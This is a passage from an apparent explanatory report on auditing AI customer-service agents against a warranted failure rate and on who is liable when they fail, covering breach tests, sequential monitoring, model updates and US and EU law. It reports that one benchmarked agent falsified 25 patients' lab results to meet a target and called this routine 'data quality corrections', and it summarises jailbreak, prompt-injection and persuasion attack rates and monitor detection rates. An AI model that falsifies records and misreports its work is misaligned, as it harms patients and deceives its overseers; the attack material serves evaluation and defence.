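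Tolerating frequent errors also made the trial affordable. To show with 95% confidence that the system missed at most 1 case in 1,000, the researchers would have needed about 3,000 people with the disease and no misses. If the same share of participants had the disease, they would have had to enroll more than 12,000 people.

The rest of the method depends on the task. IDx-DR receives one kind of image and answers one question, so researchers can recruit patients who resemble its future patients. The specialist grades give a reference diagnosis for every patient. Retinas don't change in response to the software, and patients have nothing to gain from fooling it, so the error rate in a trial is a reasonable guide to the error rate in a clinic.

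The vendor could copy part of this for honest customers' refund requests. It could fix the agent's version, set a target and compare the agent's decisions on a random sample of past requests with those of experienced staff. This would give a proper estimate of accidental refund errors, but it would reveal little about next month's fraudsters, who will write their requests after seeing which requests the agent accepts.

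### Levy and Perl's proposal for a legal failure rate

Levy and Perl propose applying something like the medical approach to high-risk AI in general. In the first stage, a public authority sets the highest acceptable failure probability, δ, and the range of variation in inputs, ε, within which the system must behave consistently. In the second stage, a statistical test calculates an upper bound on the system's failure rate, and the system passes only if the bound is no higher than δ. The developer would repeat the test after any significant update.

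The first stage is the more persuasive part. At present, the company that sells a car effectively decides how often it may fail to recognise a pedestrian, and so what risks people should have to accept. Levy and Perl compare the choice to setting a speed limit, which also permits some accidents in exchange for faster travel. They want the authority to choose δ publicly, before the test, so that the people affected can object. A published limit would also stop a developer from choosing an easy target after seeing its results.

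The second stage has serious problems. Its test assumes that the model's confidence scores follow a normal distribution when inputs change slightly at random, but this is often false for language models when the changes are typing errors. Levy and Perl suggest narrowing or redefining the range of changes until the scores fit. They report that the assumption usually holds when the test replaces words with others of similar meaning. But the certificate would then cover only changes that fit the assumption, and it could exclude the typing errors that users will still make.

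The test also starts only from inputs that the system already classifies correctly. If a braking system misses 1 pedestrian in 100 in ordinary, clear photographs, the test excludes the photographs it got wrong. The certificate would measure how stable the system's correct answers are, not how often it fails.

The arithmetic is also discouraging. To turn its sample into an upper bound, the method uses Hoeffding's inequality, a general formula for how far an average can be from the truth. Even if no failures appear, supporting a limit of p at confidence 1 − α takes

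n = ln(1/α) / (2p²)

inputs. For 1 in 1,000 at 95% confidence, n is about 1.5 million, or 500 times as many as the exact method requires for a clean result. Levy and Perl acknowledge that the formula is conservative and might stop developers from certifying systems that are safe enough.

The formula is unusable in Levy and Perl's own example, an automatic braking system. They set δ at one in a billion, the aviation limit, and the confidence level at 99%, which would require about 2.3 billion billion images. A computer that checked a million images a second would need about 73,000 years. The units also don't match, because the aviation limit is per hour of operation and the test gives a rate per image. A camera that takes 30 pictures a second produces 108,000 an hour, so a rate of one in a billion per image could mean a failure about every 9,000 hours. The example contains no measured failure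 rate, and they present it only as a proof of concept.

For an AI agent that talks to strangers, however, the method's biggest limitation is that it deliberately excludes attacks. It treats failures as random events, as aviation engineers do. Levy and Perl also warn that random sampling can miss a narrow but catastrophic weakness, which is what an attacker would look for. The vendor's agent could therefore have a valid certificate and still give out addresses to anyone who had read about such a weakness in a forum post.

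An authority could adopt the first stage without this particular test. For customer-service agents, it might rule that at most 1% of attackers with 200 attempts each may obtain another person's data, and appoint the testers itself so that vendors couldn't choose weak ones. Passing at 95% confidence would take the 299 unsuccessful campaigns calculated earlier. The authority would have to keep updating its testers' methods as real attackers improved, because a certificate based on last year's methods would soon be very weak evidence of security.

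## Monitoring the rate and deciding whether the promise was broken

Under the model clause, the vendor pays the buyer $100 for each failure above 1,000 a year. Each extra failure that someone finds therefore moves $100 from the vendor to the buyer, which gives them opposing interests in how failures are counted. They should agree on what to record, and on how many failures amount to a breach, before the agent talks to its first customer.

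### What to record

The number of conversations is easy to collect but easy to inflate. An agent with 1,200 failures in a million conversations has broken a promise of at most 1 failure in 1,000. If the log also counts 200,000 automated messages that check whether the agent is online, the measured rate falls to 1 in 1,000 and the agent appears to have kept the promise. Both sides should keep a count that leaves out such traffic.

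Complaints are a poor way to count failures. A customer whose address the agent gave to a stranger probably doesn't know about it, and a customer who talked the agent into an undeserved refund has no reason to complain. Complaints can also be slow to reveal a general decline. In early August 2025, users began reporting that Claude's answers had got worse. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, the reports were hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback, and the company didn't open the investigation that found three bugs until late August.

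An agent's own description of its work can hide a failure too. In *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents*, Li, Fung and colleagues (2025) put agents under pressure to meet targets. One agent had to invite 50 eligible patients to a clinical trial but found only 30, so it overwrote the lab results of 25 others. Its output read "Data quality corrections applied to 25 patient records", which looks like routine maintenance.

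The log should contain the whole conversation and every tool call, including which account was logged in and which record the agent retrieved. The agent should not be able to edit the log. Each entry should also include the model version, settings and instructions, so that reviewers can tell which failures followed a change in any of them.

Ordinary code can use such a log to find many disclosures by checking whether the agent retrieved a record from the wrong account. In *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026) prefer such written rules to a language model's judgement because customers and insurers can inspect the rules. Experts reviewed 300 labels produced by their rules and accepted 295 unchanged, although those labels estimated financial losses rather than leaks.

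Deciding whether a refund was improper takes judgement, and the choice of judge can determine whether the promise was broken. Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, had five language models judge the same 6,840 apparently successful attacks. One confirmed 20% of them and another 66.5%. If an audit of 10,000 conversations produced 24 suspected failures, judges with those confirmation rates would confirm about 5 and 16 of them, and only the count of 16 would be a breach under the test below. Franco also found that about a fifth of the confirmed successes in a small sample opened defensively, often like refusals, and then supplied the harmful content, so a reviewer has to read the whole reply.

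Graders do better on clear cases. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that a monitor for misbehaving coding agents caught 97.6% of clearly severe cases but only 69% of borderline ones. Before the contract starts, the vendor and buyer could have their reviewer and automated grader judge the same few hundred conversations, including many borderline ones, and write down how they resolved each disagreement.

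### Drawing the sample

A million conversations are too many to read, so the reviewer should draw a random sample from the whole year. Reading 10,000 conversations at two minutes each would take one person about eight weeks. The vendor shouldn't know in advance which conversations will be in the sample.

The model clause uses a more efficient method, in which the reviewer reads every conversation the automated grader flags and a random sample of the rest. Suppose there are 1,000 failures and the grader, as in the earlier example, catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of harmless conversations. The reviewer then reads about 10,900 flagged conversations and finds 900 failures. If the reviewer also reads 10,000 of the unflagged conversations, the estimated total number of failures will typically be off by about 100, compared with about 220 for a purely random sample of the same overall size.

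The random sample of unflagged conversations is still necessary because the grader may miss an entire type of failure. Even if the 10,000 sampled conversations contain no failures, the whole unflagged group could contain up to about 300, by the rule of three.

### The breach test

The calculation is simplest for a purely random audit. If the agent fails in exactly 1 in 1,000 conversations, an audit of 10,000 will find 10 failures on average, but chance could easily produce 12 or 13. The probability of finding c or more is

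1 − Σ (from i = 0 to c − 1) C(10,000, i) × 0.001^i × 0.999^(10,000 − i).

If the buyer declares a breach at 16 or more failures (c = 16), it will wrongly accuse a vendor exactly at the limit 4.9% of the time, and a better vendor less often. A vendor with twice the permitted rate would have 20 failures on average, and the buyer would detect the breach 84% of the time.

The table gives the lowest threshold that keeps wrongful accusations below 5% for audits of different sizes.

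| Conversations audited | Failures needed for a breach | Wrongly accuses a vendor at the limit | Catches twice the limit | Catches five times the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4 | 1.9% | 14% | 74% |
| 3,000 | 7 | 3.3% | 39% | 99% |
| 5,000 | 10 | 3.2% | 54% | Over 99% |
| 10,000 | 16 | 4.9% | 84% | Over 99% |
| 20,000 | 29 | 3.4% | 97% | Over 99% |

A small audit will usually catch an agent that fails very often, but an audit of 1,000 conversations would miss about six in seven agents that fail twice as often as promised.

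These thresholds assume that the buyer has to prove a breach. If the vendor instead had to prove compliance with the same confidence, its agent could fail at most 4 times in 10,000. With 5 to 15 failures, neither side could prove its case. Moving the burden of proof to the vendor would therefore greatly help the buyer, but it would be hard on good vendors, because an agent with half the permitted failure rate would pass only 44% of the time.

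A small audit also favors the side without the burden of proof. With 1,000 conversations, a buyer will rarely be able to prove a breach, and a vendor could not prove compliance even with no failures. The contract should therefore specify the size of the audit and who pays for it. One compromise would be to declare a breach if there are 15 or more failures in 10,000 conversations. This would wrongly find a breach 8% of the time when the vendor's failure rate is exactly at the limit, and miss a breach 10% of the time when the rate is twice the limit.

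Deciding how much the vendor owes is harder than deciding whether it is in breach. Sixteen failures in the audit suggest 1,600 in the year, which would cost the vendor $60,000. But the 95% interval runs from about 900 failures to 2,600, so the correct payment could be anywhere from nothing to $160,000. The contract should state that the payment will be based on the estimate, so that the parties don't argue about the interval.

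### Checking the total every week

A buyer won't want to wait a year to learn that its agent is leaking addresses. If it audits 10,000 conversations a year, or about 192 a week, it could recalculate the result weekly. Suppose it declares a breach as soon as the total number of failures so far is one that a vendor exactly at the promised limit would reach less than 5% of the time. Two failures in the first week would be enough. If failures are independent, the buyer will wrongly accuse a vendor at the limit about 17% of the time over the year, because each check is another chance of a false alarm.

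More frequent checks make this worse. In simulations with 200 checks, *Rank Confidence Sequences* (2026) found that a standard method for ranking language models, with a nominal error rate of 5%, made an error in 30% to 51% of runs. A method designed for repeated checking did so in 1.6%.

Such methods work like a bet, as Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues (2022), in *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference*, explain. The buyer starts with an imaginary $1 and bets that the failure rate is 1 in 500 rather than 1 in 1,000. After n audited conversations with k failures, it has

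L = (0.002/0.001)^k × (0.998/0.999)^(n − k).

L is a likelihood ratio that measures how many times more probable the results are at a failure rate of 1 in 500 than at 1 in 1,000. In the corresponding bet, each failure doubles the buyer's money, and each conversation without a failure reduces it by about 0.1%. If the true rate is 1 in 1,000, the bet is fair, since 0.001 × 2 + 0.999 × (0.998/0.999) = 1. If the true rate is lower, the buyer loses money on average.

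According to Ville's inequality, a bet that is fair or worse has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever turning $1 into $20. The buyer can therefore check L after every conversation and declare a breach when it reaches 20, with at most a 5% chance of ever wrongly accusing a compliant vendor.

| Conversations audited | Failures so far | L |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 2,000 | 5 | 4.3 |
| 3,000 | 6 | 3.2 |
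| 4,000 | 10 | 18.8 |
| 5,000 | 13 | 55 |

In this example, the buyer just misses the threshold at 4,000 conversations and has passed it by the 5,000th, about halfway through the year. Checking so often requires a stricter threshold, so after 10,000 conversations the buyer needs 19 failures instead of 16. On average, detecting an agent with twice the permitted failure rate takes 8,000 to 9,000 audited conversations, but detecting one with five times the rate takes fewer than 1,500, or about eight weeks.

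*Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences* (Howard, Ramdas and colleagues, 2018) generalises the likelihood-ratio test that Wald published in 1945. The method gives an interval for the failure rate that is updated at each check, with a confidence level that covers all the checks together. The intervals can be less than twice as wide as ordinary ones. The method would suit a buyer who wants to know the current failure rate as well as whether to declare a breach.

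The contract has to specify the alternative rate, here 1 in 500, before the audit starts. *Two ways game-theoretic probability can improve data analysis* (2023) points out that Ville's inequality doesn't justify changing the test midway.

The weekly test also assumes that the rate stays within 1 in 1,000 all the time, while the vendor's promise covers the year as a whole. If a trick posted on a forum caused 500 failures in the first week, the audit would probably find about five, and L would jump to about 26. The vendor might still finish the year with fewer than 1,000 failures. The buyer should therefore use L to decide when to investigate, and the annual count to decide what the vendor owes.

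### What a change does to the old bound

If the model changes, the old bound no longer applies, because the new version may be worse. Li and colleagues ran the same 40 scenarios on older and newer models from nine product families. The newer model deliberately broke a rule to meet its target more often than the older one in four families and less often in five. The share of runs with such a violation rose from 6.3% to 21.2% between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.5, and from 40.0% to 62.8% between Grok 4.1 and Grok 4.20. The other seven changes could have been due to chance. *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (2026) reports that the success rate of attacks on Google's open models rose by 14.7 percentage points in one generation and fell by 21.3 in the next.

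An update can also improve resistance to one kind of attack and weaken resistance to another. Franco found that attacks succeeded 2.72% of the time against Claude Fable 5 and 8.19% against Fable 5.1, mainly because one-shot persuasion worked much more often. Franco used a different attacker model for the newer version, so the size of the increase is uncertain. But in Anthropic's tests, Fable 5.1 resisted prompt injection better than Fable 5. Because customers may argue for refunds, the vendor needs to run its own persuasion tests again, whatever the developer reports about injection.

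A model's score can also change after its release. In April 2026, OpenAI scored GPT-5.5 at 0.963 for resisting known prompt injections through connected services (a 3.7% failure rate), compared with 0.998 for GPT-5.4 (0.2%). In July, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) listed GPT-5.5 at 1.000. OpenAI notes that it compares new models with the latest versions of old ones and that results vary somewhat between tests.

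Performance can change while the model stays the same. Willison, in *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality*, quotes Anthropic's explanation that a change to the software running Opus 4.1 degraded some answers for 56.5 hours. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes an instruction to keep answers short, which the company added to its coding tool in April 2026. Weeks of testing had revealed no problem, but broader tests later showed a 3% drop on one evaluation. These were declines in quality, but a security failure could arise in the same way. The vendor can't see the developer's software, but it could run 300 test conversations every day. That would give it a 95% chance of noticing a fault that made 1 in 100 of them fail.

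The vendor can cause the same problem by training the model further on its own data. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) warns that training a model this way for one task can change what it refuses in other tasks. A vendor that trains its agent on refunds should therefore also retest how the agent handles disclosures.

New tools give attackers new ways to reach the system, which the old bound doesn't cover. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that an automated attacker succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol about 0.05% of the time through chat, but 3.77% of the time through tools and outside content. The two tests used different tasks, so tools may not explain the whole difference, and neither figure measures the failure rate in ordinary use. But if the buyer connects the agent to an email inbox, the vendor needs to test attacks that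 arrive by email.

When the mix of users changes, the vendor may only need to recalculate the failure rate. Suppose the agent fails in 0.2% of refund conversations and 0.05% of others. If refunds make up 20% of conversations, the overall rate is 0.08%. If they rise to 40% after a bad batch of products, it becomes 0.11%, and the vendor breaks its promise even though the agent hasn't changed. The separate bounds for refunds and other conversations still hold if the requests within each group are similar, so the vendor only has to reweight them by the new shares. The vendor would need a new test if customers started writing in a new language.

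In *Insuring AI*, Prosiegel distinguishes changes in a model's inputs from changes in the right answer to the same input. For example, the right answer changes if the buyer shortens its refund period from 30 days to 14. Approving a refund on day 20 is then a failure, and the vendor must regrade its old refund tests under the new policy.

When a new attack appears, the bound still holds for the old attacks, but that is of little use to a buyer exposed to the new one. The vendor should test the new attack and many rewordings of it, and run new campaigns with attackers who adapt. Even then, no certificate can bound what attackers will do after testing ends.

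### Replaying old conversations

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a practical way to retest a model update. The tester takes recent conversations, removes the old model's last reply, has the new model write another and grades the result. Across several GPT-5 models, the forecast rates of bad behaviour were typically off by a factor of 1.5, and at worst by a factor of roughly 10. If a vendor forecast 0.6 failures in 1,000, an underestimate of the typical size would still leave it within its promise, but a tenfold underestimate would mean a true rate of 6 in 1,000 and break the promise.

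Replaying real conversations also reduces the risk that the model will behave better because it recognises a test. GPT-5.2 labelled 5.1% of the simulated conversations as tests, compared with 5.4% of the real ones. The buyer has the agent's logs, so it could run this retest itself if it had a simulated copy of the order database and refund system.

A replay still needs a large sample. Suppose the old model failed in 6 of 10,000 conversations and the new one failed in 14 others. If the two models were equally reliable, the new one would do at least this badly about 6% of the time. Replays also can't show how an attacker would respond to the new model's refusals, so they are better for finding accidental failures than for measuring resistance to attack.

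### Choosing a response

Retesting is the cheapest response to a planned change, especially if the developer still offers the old model and the vendor can keep using it during the test. If the new version fails, the vendor can stay with the old one while it looks for a fix.

Lowering the promise makes sense once the parties know the new rate. If the tests support only 1 in 500, the buyer must prepare for 2,000 failures a year and should pay less. The buyer also needs the right to refuse the lower promise and leave the contract, because a vendor that could lower the promise after every bad result would never break it.

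Suspending the warranty is better suited to a change whose effect nobody knows yet. Suspension moves the risk to the buyer, which is why the model clause halves the price and sets a time limit. The vendor's insurer may also pause its cover.

Withdrawing the agent is the right response if it is doing serious harm. At 3 failures in 1,000 conversations, the agent would fail about 58 times a week, which the buyer might tolerate during a short retest. At 3 in 100, it would use up the year's allowance of failures in less than two weeks. The buyer may be able to switch off only refunds and keep the rest. But if the account check breaks, the buyer should switch off the agent's access to customer records at once.

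The buyer can also respond in stages as L rises. It might require a retest when L reaches 5 and reserve the right to suspend refunds at 20. A compliant vendor has at most a 20% chance of ever having to do the retest. That false alarm rate would be high for an accusation of breach, but it is reasonable when the only consequence is a few days of testing.

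## Working out who is liable when a failure does harm

Suppose a man persuades the vendor's agent to give him his former wife's new address, then goes there and injures her. She can sue the vendor, the buyer or both. She never agreed that 1 failure in 1,000 conversations was acceptable. The warranted rate will probably come up in court, but it will settle much less of the dispute than the two companies might hope.

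### What the contract decides

A contract generally can't take away the rights of someone who isn't a party to it. For a long time this rule also worked against injured people, because courts often wouldn't let them sue a manufacturer they had no contract with. New York's highest court abandoned that restriction in *MacPherson v. Buick* (1916), when it let a driver sue a car maker over a defective wheel even though he had bought the car from a dealer.

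The contract determines which company ends up paying. If a court orders the buyer to pay the woman $2 million, the buyer can recover that money from the vendor, because a failure that costs the buyer more than $1,000 is a major failure under the model clause. If the award is $5 million, the buyer can recover only $3 million, the vendor's cap, and must bear the other $2 million. The cap doesn't reduce what the woman can claim from either company.

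She may have accepted the buyer's website terms when she opened her account, and those terms might require arbitration or limit what the buyer owes her. But they are a separate contract from the warranty.

In some American states she might be able to enforce the warranty herself, if a court treats the agent as goods. Section 2-318 of the UCC extends a seller's warranties to certain people who didn't buy the product. States can choose between three versions. The narrowest covers only the buyer's household and guests, while the broadest covers anyone who could reasonably be expected to be affected by the goods and is injured by the breach. She would still have to show that the breach caused her injury, which is hard when the promise concerns a yearly total.

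### If the rate stayed within the limit

Say the agent failed 800 times that year, so the vendor kept its promise. To win a negligence claim, the woman has to show that the vendor failed to take reasonable care and that this caused her injury.

The warranty makes it easier for her to show that the harm was foreseeable, because two companies that agree on a limit of 1,000 failures a year evidently expect some failures. The vendor might argue that the man's crime caused the injury, and courts sometimes accept such arguments when nobody could have foreseen the crime. This vendor would struggle to make that argument, because it had tested its agent against people who lie to get addresses.

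Foreseeable harm isn't enough to prove negligence, since every car maker can foresee crashes. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), Judge Learned Hand suggested that leaving out a precaution is careless if

B < P × L,

where B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of the harm it would prevent and L is the size of that harm. If 500 of the 800 failures were disclosures and the average disclosure does $400 of harm (usually none, occasionally a great deal), the expected harm is $200,000 a year. An account check that costs $50,000 a year and prevents nearly all of it is well worth having, so leaving it out would be careless. Another round of tests that costs $300,000 and prevents 50 disclosures would save only $20,000, and the formula wouldn't require it.

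Juries rarely do this arithmetic, but it explains why the overall failure rate doesn't settle the case. A vendor with a rate of 1 in 10,000 could be careless while one with a rate of 1 in 100 is careful, because the dispute is about a particular precaution that the vendor left out.

The vendor's test records could therefore help either side. They are good evidence of care if the vendor fixed the problems it found, but they strongly support the victim's case if the vendor sold the agent after its own testers found that it believed men who claimed to be a customer's husband. In *Grimshaw v. Ford* (1981), a California appeal court upheld $3.5 million in punitive damages, which punish the defendant and are added to the victim's compensation. Ford's own crash tests had revealed the danger of the Pinto's fuel tank, and the fixes were cheap.

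### If the rate exceeded the limit

If the agent failed 1,400 times, the vendor has broken its promise to the buyer, but this doesn't prove that it was negligent towards the woman. The two companies chose the limit for commercial reasons, and courts usually treat a company's own targets as evidence of what care requires rather than as a legal standard. The vendor's response to the failures matters more. If the weekly audit suggested a problem in March and the vendor left the agent running until the attack in June, she has a much stronger case.

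Causation is harder. Suppose reasonable care would have kept the total to 1,000. Then 400 of the 1,400 failures were avoidable, and if nothing distinguishes hers from the others, the chance that it was one of the avoidable ones is 400/1,400, or 29%. A claimant ordinarily has to show that carelessness *more likely than not* caused the injury. If F is the actual number of failures and C is the number that would have happened with reasonable care, the chance is

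1 − C/F,

which exceeds 50% only if carelessness more than doubled the number of failures. Some American courts have reasoned in the same way about chemicals and disease, asking whether exposure at least doubled the claimant's risk.

The conversation log may let her avoid relying on statistics. If the extra failures came from a trick that the vendor knew about, and the log shows that the man used it, she can point to the cause directly. The model clause requires these records to be kept for only two years, which may be too short, since many injured people have longer than that to sue.

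### Product liability and safer designs

The woman could also claim that the agent was a defective product. American law distinguishes a manufacturing defect, such as a crack in one bottle, from a defect in the product's design. A maker is liable for a manufacturing defect even if it took every possible precaution, so a low failure rate would be no defence if each bad conversation counted as one. A court would more likely treat the problem as a design defect, because every customer uses the same software.

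Under the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, a design is defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced the foreseeable risks and omitting it made the product not reasonably safe. The account check is an obvious candidate for such an alternative. A rival agent that fails 1 time in 10,000 at a similar price would also be good evidence against this vendor. Courts in some states instead ask whether the product was as safe as ordinary consumers expect. Under either test, disclosing the failure rate to the buyer doesn't help the vendor much, since the woman never saw the figure and couldn't have protected herself if she had.

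Courts disagree about whether software is a product. In *Garcia v. Character.AI*, a court let a product liability claim proceed against the developer of a chatbot that allegedly contributed to a teenager's suicide. According to UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product*, the court accepted that the app could be a product because the claims concerned its design rather than the ideas it expressed. The parties later agreed to settle. The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, argues in a model bill for US states that courts have applied product liability to software inconsistently and left injured people without reliable remedies.

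Most of the people whose addresses leak will suffer no physical injury, and product liability usually doesn't cover them. They may also have trouble suing in US federal courts, which require a concrete harm. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), a credit agency wrongly flagged 8,185 people as possible matches for names on a government list of terrorists and other criminals. The Supreme Court let only the 1,853 whose files had gone to other businesses claim damages for the error. A customer whose address reached a stranger is more like those 1,853 than the rest, but may still struggle to prove any loss.

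### When meeting a standard is a defence

In court, a vendor's compliance with a recognised standard usually counts as evidence in its favour but doesn't win the case. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugboats without working radios missed a storm warning and lost their barges. Few tugs carried such radios at the time, but Judge Hand held the owner liable anyway, because a whole industry can be slow to adopt a sensible precaution. The *Restatement* treats safety regulations similarly. Breaking one makes a product defective with respect to the risk the rule addresses, but complying with one doesn't prove that the product is safe.

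A warranted failure rate deserves less weight than a regulation, because two companies chose it and nobody represented the people whose addresses might leak.

Federal approval can be a complete defence when Congress has said that it overrides state law. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), a balloon catheter burst during a patient's heart procedure. The FDA had approved the catheter through its most demanding process, which took an average of about 1,200 hours per application. The Supreme Court ruled 8 to 1 that the patient couldn't use state law to argue that the design should have been safer. Patients can still sue if the manufacturer broke the FDA's requirements.

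The defence is narrow even in medicine. Twelve years earlier, in *Medtronic v. Lohr*, the court let claims proceed over a pacemaker that had gone through a quicker review, which took 20 hours on average and focused mainly on whether the device resembled one already on sale. IDx-DR, the eye-screening system, went through a third kind of review, so its maker can't simply rely on *Riegel*. No American agency approves customer-service agents, so the vendor has no comparable approval to cite.

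Congress could also block these claims without approving any product. An analysis published by the Senate Commerce Committee warned that a proposed ban on state AI regulation would stop lawsuits over injuries and deaths, because the Supreme Court has treated product liability claims as a form of regulation. It therefore matters whether a bill that overrides state AI laws expressly preserves people's right to sue.

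### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

The EU's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) will make European law much clearer about software. It covers products placed on the market from 9 December 2026 and counts software as a product, including AI systems that customers use over the internet. It doesn't cover free, open-source software developed outside a business.

Member states must pass laws implementing the directive by the same date. If a state is late, an injured person generally can't rely on the directive itself against a private company, so the vendor and any claimant need to check each country's law.

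Only individuals can claim under the directive, so the buyer, a company, would still depend on its contract. The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property that isn't used only for work, and the loss of personal data files. It doesn't cover purely financial losses or breaches of privacy. The injured woman could use it, but a customer whose only harm was a leaked address would have to use the EU's data protection law, the GDPR. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that a leak doesn't by itself prove that a company's security was inadequate, but that the company has to prove its security was appropriate. Good test results might help the vendor or buyer prove that.

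A product is defective under the directive if it doesn't provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must take account of cybersecurity requirements that affect safety. The test concerns what the public can expect, so the vendor can't set the standard by agreeing with its buyer on a failure rate of 1 in 1,000. If a defect in the agent contributed to the harm, the vendor owes no less because an attacker was also to blame.

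The injured person doesn't have to show that anyone was careless, so the problem of telling the 400 avoidable failures from the other 1,000 largely disappears. She must still prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but several rules make this easier:

- If her claim is plausible, a court can order the vendor to disclose relevant evidence, such as test records. If the vendor refuses, the court presumes that the agent was defective.
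- The court also presumes a defect if the agent broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm, or obviously malfunctioned in normal use.
- If technical complexity makes the proof excessively difficult, she only needs to show that a defect, or its link to the injury, is likely. The vendor can then try to prove otherwise.

A manufacturer can normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the product left its control. This defence isn't available if the defect came from an update the manufacturer controlled, or from its failure to supply a security update. The vendor runs the agent on its own systems and can change it at any time, so it couldn't easily blame an attack invented after the sale. It might argue that nobody could have discovered the weakness with the scientific knowledge of the time, but researchers have been writing about attacks on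 AI agents for years.

Under the directive, companies can't use a contract to limit what they owe an injured person. If several companies are liable for the same damage, the person can claim full compensation from any one of them. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) lists four parties that might share responsibility for an agent: the model's developer, the cloud provider, the company that customised the agent and the user who gave it a task. A vendor that paid the woman in full could try to recover part of the money from the model's developer, but might recover very little because of the developer's standard liability cap.

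### Safe harbours

The United States has debated similar rules for software, but Congress has not passed them. In its National Cybersecurity Strategy of March 2023, the Biden administration proposed making software companies liable if they failed to take reasonable precautions, and stopping powerful sellers from disclaiming all liability by contract. Companies that followed secure development practices would be protected from liability, an arrangement known as a safe harbour.

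Jim Dempsey, a cybersecurity law specialist, proposed two liability rules for software flaws in 2024. A list of well-known flaws, such as passwords written into the code, would set a minimum standard. A company that sold software with one of these flaws would be liable for the resulting harm, however careful its process had been. If the flaw was harder to find, good development practices would protect the company from liability.

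This approach could suit AI agents. The minimum standard might say that an agent must not be able to retrieve records from any account other than the one logged in. The safe harbour might require tests by adaptive attackers before every model change. An inspector could check both without knowing the failure rate.

Since 2018, Ohio's safe harbour law has given companies a defence to certain data breach lawsuits if their security programmes reasonably followed a recognised framework. The law also rewards good practices, and companies don't have to show how often their security fails.

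The Trump administration has said it prefers lawsuits to new rules. In *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, Stanciuc (2026) quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent telling Congress that safety is best guaranteed if "the creators are liable for what they build and generate". But legal experts doubt that current law would achieve this. The main federal hacking law requires intent, which is hard to prove when an agent acted on its own. It is also often unclear whether to blame the model's developer or the business that used it. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, warned that current law might hold nobody liable when an agent does something that would be a crime if a person did it.

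Besides relying on lawsuits, the White House has given developers of the most advanced models until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

### AI liability bills in Congress

Members of Congress have proposed several ways to fill these gaps. None of the proposals in the table is law. The third column is a judgement about how each would treat a developer with good evidence of a low failure rate.

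| Proposal | Basis of liability or protection | Value of a low failure rate | Stage reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| RISE Act, June 2025 | Protection in return for disclosure | Little, since disclosure earns the protection | Introduced in the Senate |
| AI LEAD Act, September 2025 | Defective products | Evidence of a reasonable design | Introduced in the Senate |
| Trump America AI Act, March 2026 | Failure to prevent foreseeable harm | Evidence of care | Discussion draft |
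| Hawley–Murphy bill, October 2026 | Hacking by AI agents | Evidence of reasonable limits | Introduced in the Senate |
| CLAIM Act, October 2026 | Harm caused by agents, even with reasonable care | Fewer claims, but no defence | Discussion draft |
| SAFE AI Act, December 2026 | Models' unintended actions against third parties | Probably no defence | Discussion draft |

The AI LEAD Act is the most relevant to a warranted rate. It would let individuals and government lawyers sue AI developers for defective design, failure to warn and breach of express warranty, according to a summary from the Senate Judiciary Committee. An injured customer might then be able to sue on the vendor's "at most 1 in 1,000" warranty, whichever version of section 2-318 her state had adopted. Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* explains that a court could also infer a design defect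 without proof of a specific one, if the incident was of a kind that ordinarily results from a defect and was not caused solely by something else.

Under that bill, a company that uses an AI system could be liable for misusing it or changing it without permission, but could ask the court to dismiss the case against it if the developer was available and solvent, as Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025) explains. The bill would apply to any lawsuit filed after it became law, even if the harm happened earlier.

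The RISE Act takes the opposite approach. VentureBeat's *Senator's RISE Act would require AI developers to list training data* (2025) calls it the first stand-alone bill to combine a conditional liability shield for AI developers with a duty to disclose information about their models. The shield is for tools used by professionals such as doctors and lawyers, who would remain responsible for their own work. It wouldn't protect a vendor whose agent talks directly to shoppers.

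Other proposals depend on reasonable care. Senator Marsha Blackburn's Trump America AI Act would require developers and the companies that use their systems to prevent foreseeable harm, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026). Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reports that senators were discussing in September whether the commerce secretary should be able to demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps. The draft under discussion would also have overridden state AI laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026).

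Two more recent proposals respond to incidents in which agents attacked outside systems. Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy want developers and operators to face civil and criminal liability for hacking by their agents (Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act would go further and make developers responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care, so their liability wouldn't depend on which of the 1,400 failures were avoidable.

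The SAFE AI Act is the only one of the three leading bills on frontier AI with sponsors from both parties, although only one sponsor is a Republican. The sponsors' November announcement of its outline stresses safety rules and civil penalties and doesn't mention liability to injured people (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026)). The discussion draft that followed would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. Most of its measures would start 18 months after it became law. The bill targets companies that build the most advanced models, so in the running example it would probably affect the model's developer more than the vendor.

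### Should a certified rate limit liability?

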